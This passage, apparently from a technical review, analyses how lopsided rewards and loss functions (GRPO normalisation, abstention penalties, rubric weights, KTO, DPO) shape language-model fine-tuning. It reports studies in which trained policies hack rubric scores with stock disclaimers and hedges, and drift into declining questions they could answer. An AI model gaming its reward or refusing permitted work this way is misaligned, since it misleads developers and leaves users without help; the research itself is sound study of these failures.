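A lone lapse loses exactly as much as a lone excellent answer gains, even though the developer's score penalizes a lapse three times as much as it rewards an excellent answer. When one response in a group of G differs from the rest, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √(G−1) if it scores higher and −√(G−1) if it scores lower, regardless of the size of the gap. The lopsidedness remains only in groups that contain both a lapse and an excellent answer, where a balanced score would have given them −2 and +2. If the algorithm subtracted the average without dividing, the lone lapse would get −2.63 and the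 lone excellent answer +0.88, preserving the three-to-one ratio.

When faults and merits are both rare, most groups with any difference in scores have a single odd response. If the policy writes 2% lapses, 2% excellent answers and 96% adequate ones, 24% of groups of eight have one odd response and only 4% have more than one. The other 72% contain eight equal scores and provide no training signal. A real reward model, however, would rarely give eight adequate answers exactly the same score. Dividing by the spread of scores in the group would then enlarge trivial differences, so the policy could learn the reward model's quirks from these groups.

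Che and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Once the model declines so often that each group contains at most one answer, GRPO treats every λ as 1. If λ is 4.5, the developer wants the model to answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but GRPO encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. Variants that subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation keep the intended penalty.

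### Penalties and the drift towards silence

Training with these hand-set rewards provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of balanced and lopsided scores. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles about who is lying, changing little except the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never said "I don't know" and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it declined to answer about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and was wrong less than 2% of the time. With a penalty of 20, it declined to answer any of them.

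In a second experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter model and harder mathematics problems, a larger penalty prevented more wrong answers but also lost many more correct ones. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered the share of correct answers by only one percentage point, to 87.6%. Raising the penalty to 10 cut wrong answers by another 3.5 points, to 2.75%, but the model then declined 34% of the problems, and its share of correct answers fell by nearly 25 points, to about 63%.

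In both experiments, models trained with a heavier penalty were more cautious. The logic-puzzle experiment used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty kept its intended size. The effect was much less regular in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), which kept the scores for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and trained separate models with the score for declining set at −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. With declining scored at −1, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the score further made little difference.

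A model that followed the scores exactly would hardly have reacted to the first step, because when declining scores −0.9, answering is still better whenever the chance of being right exceeds 5%. Normalisation is a likely cause of the jump, because the sweep used TruthRL, which *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes as training with GRPO. In a group with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", all eight scores are equal if declining scores −1, so the advantage of declining is zero. If declining scores −0.9 or 0, its advantage is 2.65. On questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, the smallest preference for declining therefore has the same effect as a large one.

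A fixed score for declining also doesn't account for how hard the question is. *TIAR* (2026) proposes setting the score from the model's success rate in the current group of attempts. Declining would earn 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed, so it would be rewarded only on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Even without normalisation, a heavy penalty can stop a model from answering questions it could get right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model that got 70% of grade-school mathematics problems right. They predicted that the turning point between answering and abstaining would be a penalty of p/(1−p) for a model with an overall success rate of p, or 2.3 for this model. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of new problems in both runs.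 A model should still answer under a penalty of 9 when it is more than 90% confident, and a model that averages 70% on such problems probably solves many of them nearly every time.

Che and colleagues explain how this can happen. The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, but a real network shares its weights across prompts. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the general tendency to answer, even on easy questions. The KL penalty should move the policy back towards the reference model, which answers nearly everything. But when the policy answers with probability q, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty are both multiplied by q(1−q). Both gradients vanish as q approaches zero, so the policy continues to answer almost nothing. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like steady improvement on the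 developer's chart.

They proved this for a simplified model and then observed it in real ones. Within ten updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters eventually recovered, as their theory allows. The logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 10 behaved similarly, declining 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question and report its confidence, rewarding accurate confidence during training, and discarding low-confidence answers only after deployment.

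Penalties don't have to make a model passive if something else rewards it for acting. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents that carry out tasks on a computer. A penalty for forbidden actions with no reward for success reduced task success to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. When they combined a penalty for destructive commands with a reward for completing the task, those commands fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, and productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was low either way, at 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, and the difference was within the variation between runs. They recommend penalising specific bad actions, never a lack of progress alone, and pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct action. For candour, this would mean penalising a false statement about the trials and rewarding an accurate account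 of them.

### The same payoff, different outcomes

The effect of a score also depends on how well the policy can do what the score rewards. In their main experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov gave models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. When it did not, the model could say so and list everything that did follow, which earned a reward if a checker accepted the list, or it could bluff by claiming that the conclusion followed, which always earned a smaller reward. Honesty earns a higher average reward than bluffing when the larger reward, multiplied by the fraction of lists the checker accepts, exceeds the smaller one.

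They set the reward for honesty 8% lower than the reward for bluffing and trained a model that started out 94% honest. In three runs, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before recovering to between 20% and 47%. They then took the same starting model and first trained it with rewards only for verified answers, which hardly changed its honesty but raised the success rate of its lists from 66% to 77%. Under the rewards that had made the first model less honest, this one stayed at least 67% honest throughout. A developer may therefore be able to protect a virtue by first making the model good at it and then lowering the reward.

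Rewarding honesty too much caused a different problem. In a similar task, two models had to say whether a program was correct or buggy. Answering "correct" earned a reward without any check, while answering "buggy" earned one only if the model gave an input that made the program fail. Before training, the models recognised 80% and 74% of the correct programs. When reporting a bug earned twice as much on average as calling a buggy program correct, those figures were 79% and 78% after training. When it earned three times as much, they fell to 45% and 52%, although the models also found more of the real bugs. Bug reports on correct programs could never earn a reward, but the models made them anyway because what they had learned from buggy programs spread to correct ones. A score that rewards admitting weak evidence too generously could similarly lead models to say the evidence is weak for treatments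 that work well.

### Making the score lopsided on purpose

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues deliberately made the score lopsided in 2024. Their log-sigmoid transformation flattens scores above that of a good-enough answer, because they argued that a reward model cannot reliably tell very good answers apart. If the adequate insomnia answer is good enough and the original scores are balanced at −2, 0 and 2, the transformed scores relative to the adequate answer are −1.43 for a lapse and +0.57 for an excellent answer. With β at 0.5, the best policy then produces 0.9% lapses, 48.7% adequate answers and 50.4% excellent ones. The fault-heavy score of −3, 0 and 1 gives almost the same mix with β at 1.

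If the reward model were perfect, this would waste an opportunity, because the balanced score leads to 70.2% excellent answers. The transformation is worth using only if some of the answers that the reward model rates as excellent are not. This seems to have been true in the experiments. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful or harmless, using reward models with 220 million parameters. A larger reward model and a prompted LLM judge, neither of which was used in training, both preferred the policies trained on transformed scores at every level of drift from the starting model. At equal drift, these policies produced fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones.

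Training on the transformed scores also made two shortcuts much less common. Training on raw harmlessness scores had led the policy to tell users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, and training on raw helpfulness scores had led it to write lists. This shows that weighing faults more heavily doesn't have to lead to stock caution. Here the policy learned stock caution because the raw score kept rising with more of it, and flattening the top of the score removed much of that incentive.

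Replacing the good-enough answer's score with a fixed value of zero for every prompt made performance worse, because the zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. Subtracting the good-enough score without flattening the scores made no difference, as the formula for the best policy predicts.

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models often score equally good answers very differently. When the question was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. Their newer approach scores each response several times with a few of the network's connections randomly switched off, estimates how uncertain the score is, and groups responses whose scores are probably close. The groups get scores of 0,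 1, 2 and so on.

This can completely remove the lopsidedness from a score. If the method distinguishes all three levels of candour, scores of −3, 0 and 1 become 0, 1 and 2, with equal steps. If it treats the adequate and excellent answers as equal, they become 0, 1 and 1, and the policy gets no extra reward for improving on an adequate answer. The outcome depends on how large a difference the developer sets the method to ignore.

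Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether a small preference for hedging could take over a policy. They trained reward models mainly on pairs in which one response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 10% or 20% of pairs, the responses were equally correct and the preferred one used words such as "possibly". With 20% hedging pairs, the policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as the hedges multiplied. Its answer to a riddle went from "possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino" to text with "possibly" in nearly every clause. Grouping the scores largely prevented this, and the policy settled on a sensible answer. Cutting off extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

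The experiment is closely relevant to candour, because the reward model scored expressions of doubt slightly higher, with no limit on how many it rewarded. Training can produce excessive hedging whenever each additional hedge raises the score a little, even if the model doesn't penalise losing a hedge more than it rewards gaining one. Saturation would have helped if the score had stopped rising after a reasonable caveat.

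Grouping the scores improved the policy by more than the variation between runs in 10 of 24 comparisons, which covered four existing reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks. It made no clear difference in the other 14. The gains were largest where training on the raw scores had done serious damage. With ArmoRM and a weak KL penalty, the model averaged 19.1% on a mathematics benchmark after training on raw scores and 38.0% after training on grouped scores. It had scored 47.2% before this training, so grouping limited the damage but did not make the training worthwhile.

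### Rubrics with penalties

Developers who use rubrics choose the weights themselves, and a penalty need not mean what it seems to. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that its description fits the response and 0 if not. Avoiding a fault with a weight of −2 therefore adds as much as showing a merit with a weight of 2. Lopsidedness comes from the total weight the rubric gives to each type of criterion.

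Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. They suggest this is natural, because a rubric writer can list what a good answer includes but not every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or overconfident.

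Training changed the policy in line with the rubric's weights. The share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "get this right" and "avoid this" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. In a run on medical questions with an accurate judge, three frontier models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less correct, less relevant and much less concise. The link to the weights is only a correlation, since nobody trained a second policy on the same rubrics with heavier penalties. But we would expect this result from a score that rewards merits more than it penalizes faults, and adding a disclaimer to every answer is one of the easiest ways to earn points for merits.

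Some developers respond with a veto. In *CARE* (2026), certain criteria exist to stop the policy from gaming the score, and violating any one of them sets the whole score to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, cancels the credit for the answer and its merits when the judge confirms a listed pitfall. Unlike with an ordinary penalty, the points lost to a fault then depend on the rest of the response. Suppose overstating the evidence triggers a veto. An insomnia answer that would otherwise score 0.9 loses 0.9 by overstating, while a poor one that would otherwise score 0.2 gains only 0.2 when an editor corrects the overstatement. If good answers are mostly honest and poor ones mostly are not, the removal loss will be far larger than the addition gain. Training would strongly protect honesty in good answers but reward the policy little for fixing a single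 fault in a poor one. If every response in a group triggers the veto, all the scores are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that score each criterion by how much more probable "Yes" is than "No". A criterion's *reward gain* is the average difference in score between responses that meet it and responses that don't, and it varies widely between criteria. Suppose it is 30 for mentioning the usual dose of a supplement, and 10 each for admitting weak evidence and warning about side effects. An answer that gives only the dose would then beat one that does only the other two, even though the second meets more criteria. If a judge's scores generally differed more over faults than over merits, the total score would have a negativity bias that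 the rubric's author didn't intend.

Correcting a lopsided score by rescaling every criterion to the same reward gain can make rankings worse. Fan and colleagues tried this using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups that a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. The judge often cannot reliably assess criteria with small reward gains, and scaling them up also scales up its errors.

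They had more success limiting extreme scores. For each group of responses, their method finds a typical low score and a typical high score across all the criteria, then moves any score outside that range to the nearest end. This keeps a single very low or very high score from deciding how a response is rated overall. The log-sigmoid transformation limits only the high scores and leaves severe faults at almost their full weight.

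Fan and colleagues trained a writing model with GRPO on each version of the score, with three runs per version. On a writing benchmark scored from 10 to 100, the model got 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores, 48.5 after training on scores converted to probabilities, and 52.2 after training on scores limited at both ends. This suggests that extreme low scores can distort training as well as extreme high ones, at least when they come from a judge's confidence about single criteria. A large deduction may mean the response has a serious fault, or only that the judge was unusually sure about a minor one.

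None of these experiments varied only the balance between faults and merits in a learned score for a virtue. A direct test would train the same model separately on two sets of scores for the three levels of candour, −3, 0 and 1 in one and −2, 0 and 2 in the other, each with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the calculations above are right, the fault-heavy score should produce more merely adequate answers than the balanced one early in training without the division, and adding the division should shrink the difference.

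## Training objectives with an asymmetry of their own

A policy trained on balanced preferences can still learn unevenly from good and bad examples, because the loss function may treat them differently. Some popular methods train the policy directly on labelled responses, without a separate reward model, so the loss function alone determines how much each response counts. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) has separate weights for good and bad examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, has no such weights, but some researchers argue that it still suppresses bad responses faster than it promotes good ones.

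### How KTO works

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, modelled their loss on the value function in prospect theory. Each training example is a prompt, one response and a label, either desirable or undesirable. The method first calculates an *implied reward* for the response:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to write the response, and negative if it is less likely.

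The method then compares the implied reward with a reference point, z₀, which is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. This equals the average implied reward of the policy's own responses. Exact calculation would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, and replace any negative estimate with zero. If training raises the probability of a desirable answer crudely, z₀ rises too, so the answer's reward gains little relative to it.

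Finally, a logistic function turns the difference into a value:

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\text{sigmoid}(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\text{sigmoid}(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here β sets how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for the two labels. The loss is the weight minus the value. Its push on the response's log-probability, upwards for a desirable response and downwards for an undesirable one, has the size

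$$\text{push} = \lambda\,\beta\,s\,(1-s), \qquad s = \text{sigmoid}(\beta(r-z_0))$$

Suppose the candid insomnia answer is labeled "desirable" and the bare one "undesirable". For easy arithmetic, let β be 1 (the usual value is 0.1) and z₀ be 0.5. The policy is 4.5 times as likely as the reference model to write the candid answer, so r is 1.5. It is 0.61 times as likely to write the bare one, so r is −0.5. Each answer is one unit from the reference point, in the direction the developer wants.

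| | Value | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer, weight 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 upwards |
| Bare answer, weight 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 downwards |
| Bare answer, weight 2 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.39 downwards |

With equal weights, the two pushes are equally strong. Doubling the undesirable weight doubles the push against the bare answer. The labels are the same in both cases, so this asymmetry comes entirely from the weights the developer chose.

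Equal weights don't always produce equal pushes, however. If the implied rewards were 1 for the candid answer and −1 for the bare one, and the reference point z₀ were 0.5, the candid answer would be 0.5 above z₀ and the bare one 1.5 below it. The upward push on the candid answer would then be 0.24, stronger than the downward push of 0.15 on the bare one. This difference disappears when z₀ is close to zero, as it tends to be if developers have already fine-tuned the model on the desirable examples.

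The undesirable weight also differs from the loss aversion coefficient in prospect theory because it applies to every response labeled undesirable, on either side of the reference point. A desirable response below the reference point would count as a loss in prospect theory, but in KTO it keeps the desirable weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues point this out and leave to future work a version that treats such cases as losses.

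### What changing the weights did

KTO did as well as DPO or better at every size when used to train seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to test prompts with the dataset's own responses. In a separate test, people preferred a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to the dataset's own in 72.9% of comparisons when it was trained with KTO and 62.1% when it was trained with DPO.

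They then varied the desirable weight while keeping the undesirable weight at 1. The training data contained equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The table gives scores on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), a set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) and programming (HumanEval).

| Desirable weight | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
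| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

A desirable weight of 0.5 makes bad examples count double, which is close to the average loss aversion that researchers have estimated from people's bets. This weighting gave by far the worst score on BIG-Bench Hard. Making good examples count double also lowered scores, and equal weights were best on both reasoning benchmarks. The programming scores show no clear pattern.

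Unequal numbers of examples can also create an imbalance, since ten bad examples with a weight of 1 affect training about as much as one with a weight of 10. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the examples so that the desirable ones have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. When they discarded 90% of the desirable examples for one model and raised the weight of the rest to about 13, the model still outperformed one trained with DPO. They suggest that gains deserve slightly more weight because most benchmarks reward good answers more than the avoidance of bad ones. They think giving losses more weight might work better for preventing toxic output.

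Changing the shape of the value function affected scores at least as much as changing the weights. Removing the reference point lowered the score on each reasoning benchmark by about 4 points. Replacing the logistic function with a straight line, so that the value never levels off, reduced the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 6.1.

Later work has also improved KTO without adjusting the balance between good and bad examples. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) weighted each step of a model's reasoning by how typical it was of successful or failed attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 34.1% of a set of factual questions correctly before training, 35.5% after KTO and 37.3% after MR-ALIGN.

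### Does KTO's success show that people are loss averse?

The success of KTO, a loss inspired by prospect theory, does not show that the preference data contain loss aversion, because the version of KTO that worked best has none. It weights gains and losses equally, so its logistic function values a gain of one unit exactly as much as it devalues a loss of one unit.

DPO's formula is the more loss averse of the two. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that its implied value function is the log-sigmoid, which weighs a shortfall from the reference point more heavily than an equal surplus. When they used this function in KTO, scores fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. If benchmark scores were evidence of annotators' psychology, this result would count against loss aversion. Either way, the asymmetry comes from DPO's formula and would be there even if every annotator weighed gains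 and losses equally.

KTO's success also has explanations that don't involve psychology. KTO gives almost no weight to responses far from the reference point on either side. With β at 1, the weight is only 0.007 at a distance of five units. Training therefore mostly ignores a response labelled "desirable" if the policy assigns it a very low probability. This helps when the label is wrong, but it can also mean ignoring a difficult but correct example.

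Ethayarajh and colleagues think that methods like DPO and KTO work partly because they reflect human biases. But they describe the value function for money as "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". A follow-up paper, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), uses another part of prospect theory, its account of how people misjudge probabilities. The researchers repeatedly updated the reference model to a recent copy of the policy and limited how much any one token could affect training. With these changes, models trained on a fixed set of responses did as well as models trained on fresh ones, which had otherwise won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often.

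The change also helped in mathematics, where a program checks the answers, so annotator bias can't affect the labels. It let a model learn just as well while collecting new answers 64 times less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases might still matter because reasoning uses human language, but they acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend to text generation. A simpler explanation is that the change stabilises training.

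### Does DPO suppress faster than it promotes?

DPO uses the same loss as an ordinary reward model, but replaces the reward model's score with β times the policy's own implied reward:

$$L = -\log\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

The implied reward is still one number per response, so the dispute is only about how fast training moves the two responses.

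Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argue that it lowers the rejected response faster than it raises the chosen one. Let x_chosen and x_rejected be the policy's probabilities for the two responses divided by the reference model's. The loss is then −log(x_chosen^β / (x_chosen^β + x_rejected^β)), and the sizes of its two gradients stand in the ratio

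$$\left|\frac{\partial L/\partial x_{\text{chosen}}}{\partial L/\partial x_{\text{rejected}}}\right| = \frac{x_{\text{rejected}}}{x_{\text{chosen}}}$$

Suppose training has raised x_chosen to 1.5 and lowered x_rejected to 0.5. The ratio of x_rejected to x_chosen is then 1/3, so a small fall in x_rejected reduces the loss three times as much as an equal rise in x_chosen. This difference grows as training moves the two values further apart. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO trains a model to avoid rejected responses but fails to train it to write preferred ones.

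The argument depends on measuring change in x. If it is measured in log-probabilities instead, the gradients are equal and opposite, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logs. With β at 1, the gradients in x are −0.17 and 0.50. Multiplying each by its own x gives the gradients in log x, −0.25 and 0.25.

Equal steps in log-probability would move the chosen response further than the rejected one by Feng and colleagues' measure. Raising 1.5 by 10% adds 0.15, while lowering 0.5 by 10% subtracts 0.05. So the direction of the asymmetry depends on the scale, as it did with saturation. Training adjusts the network's weights, not x or log x directly, and Feng and colleagues ran no experiments to show how the two probabilities respond.

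An asymmetry remains because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 20%, x_chosen cannot exceed 5 and its log cannot exceed about 1.6, while the log of x_rejected can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a policy can therefore minimise the loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen response's probability.

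### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The chosen response can even lose probability. Suppose the policy's log-probability for the candid answer falls by 2 and its log-probability for the bare answer falls by 6. The difference has grown by 4, so with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, even though the policy is now only about a seventh as likely to write the candid answer.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with one prompt and two one-word responses. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" became much more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals over harmful answers, but its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

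This happens because the responses are similar. The network represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Training reinforces the difference between them, and other words, even ones with the opposite meaning, can match that difference better than "No" does. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern over time, with the chosen response's log-probability rising slowly and then declining while the rejected response's fell throughout.

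This is a problem for training on matched pairs. The two insomnia answers differ in only one sentence, so DPO could make the policy less likely to write the bare answer without making it more likely to write the candid one. Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score that identifies the pairs most responsible for the problem, and removing those pairs largely prevented the loss of refusals. But using this filter when training for candour might discard the pairs that isolate it best.

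An alternative is to change the loss. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) adds a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, and another that penalises very low probabilities for words in the rejected one. It includes the second term because rejected responses often contain correct grammar and sound reasoning that the policy should keep. SLIME outperformed DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, on three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. But Razin and colleagues had found that adding a term like the first was less effective at preserving refusals than filtering the data.

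### Learning from wrong answers alone

Reinforcement learning can also treat good and bad examples differently. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. One version learned only from its correct answers, and another only from its wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved in a single attempt, and in at least one of 256 attempts.

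| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, using GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Punishing mistakes alone improved accuracy on single attempts almost as much as full training did, and it preserved more of the model's ability to find different solutions. The AIME differences are less impressive than they look because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

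This happens because reward and punishment affect the alternative words differently. Suppose the policy is completing the sentence "The evidence that it works is" and gives "weak" a probability of 50%, "thin" 30% and "strong" 20%. The network computes these probabilities from a raw score for each word, called a *logit*. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, rewarding a response that used "weak" changes the logits in the proportions +0.25 for "weak", −0.15 for "thin" and −0.10 for "strong", so "thin", the other good word, falls more than "strong", the bad one. Punishing a response that used "strong" changes them in the proportions −0.16 for "strong", +0.10 for "weak" and +0.06 for "thin", so both good words rise.

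This works only because the policy already favours good alternatives. If its most likely alternative to "strong" were "compelling", punishing "strong" would mostly promote another overstatement. A penalty for overstated evidence is therefore most likely to produce candour in a model that is already fairly candid.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that the result does not hold for all of them. Learning only from mistakes worked reasonably well on the model Zhu and colleagues had used, but it damaged the reasoning of a second model, and a third made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. When the third model learned only from correct answers, it began to guess answers without working them out.

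Tang and colleagues used both correct and wrong answers and varied their weights. Results on new problems were best when wrong answers counted twice as much as correct ones. The resemblance to human loss aversion is a coincidence. A program marked the answers, so the data contained no human preferences, and the heavier penalty helped by keeping the policy's answers varied.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer a new question, they picked the option to which the first copy gave a high probability and the second a low one. Increasing the wrong examples from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the correct examples typically added less than one. Plausible wrong answers helped most, and *Not All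 Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this finding by training a model to generate them.

That seems to conflict with the finding that similar pairs cause trouble in DPO. The results probably differ because Hamdan and Yuret trained separate copies of the model on good and bad examples, so learning to recognise a near miss could not make the correct answer less likely in the copy trained on correct answers. The drawback is that their combined model can choose between options but can't easily write text.

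### Stored mistakes

Zhu and colleagues' policy generated new answers throughout training. Once it stopped making a mistake, the mistake disappeared from the data and training no longer pushed against it. Developers often save time by reusing answers from an earlier version of the policy, and then the push can continue long after the policy has stopped making the mistake. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that the simplest training objective then rewards the policy for moving further and further from the stored bad answers, until its output degenerates. DPO also trains on stored answers and carries a similar risk, although its push weakens as the gap between the two responses in a pair grows.

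For this reason, several methods for training on stored answers favour good examples instead. AsymRE, developed at Meta, lowers the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. If half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, the usual baseline of 0.5 gives them advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. A baseline of 0.25 gives +0.75 and −0.25, so good answers count three times as much as bad ones. In a comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4, but GRPO did better on the three sets from the AMC and AIME competitions. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a term that makes the policy imitate its older version. That term would stabilise training by itself, so the extra weight on good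 answers may not be the reason AsymRE helps.

Adjusting the balance between good and bad answers may also be too coarse, because the effect of a penalty depends on which words it hits. Tang and colleagues found that penalising words in wrong answers kept the policy's output varied when the policy had given those words high probability, but made its output narrower when it had given them low probability. *BAPO* (2025) similarly reports that letting more of the low-probability words from good answers influence training improved performance, while letting in more of those from bad answers reduced it. *ASymPO* (2026) adjusts for this automatically by dividing each answer's loss by how improbable its words currently are, on average, under the policy. This reduces the penalty on a bad answer that the policy has almost stopped producing, without the developer having to choose a fixed discount for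 all bad answers.
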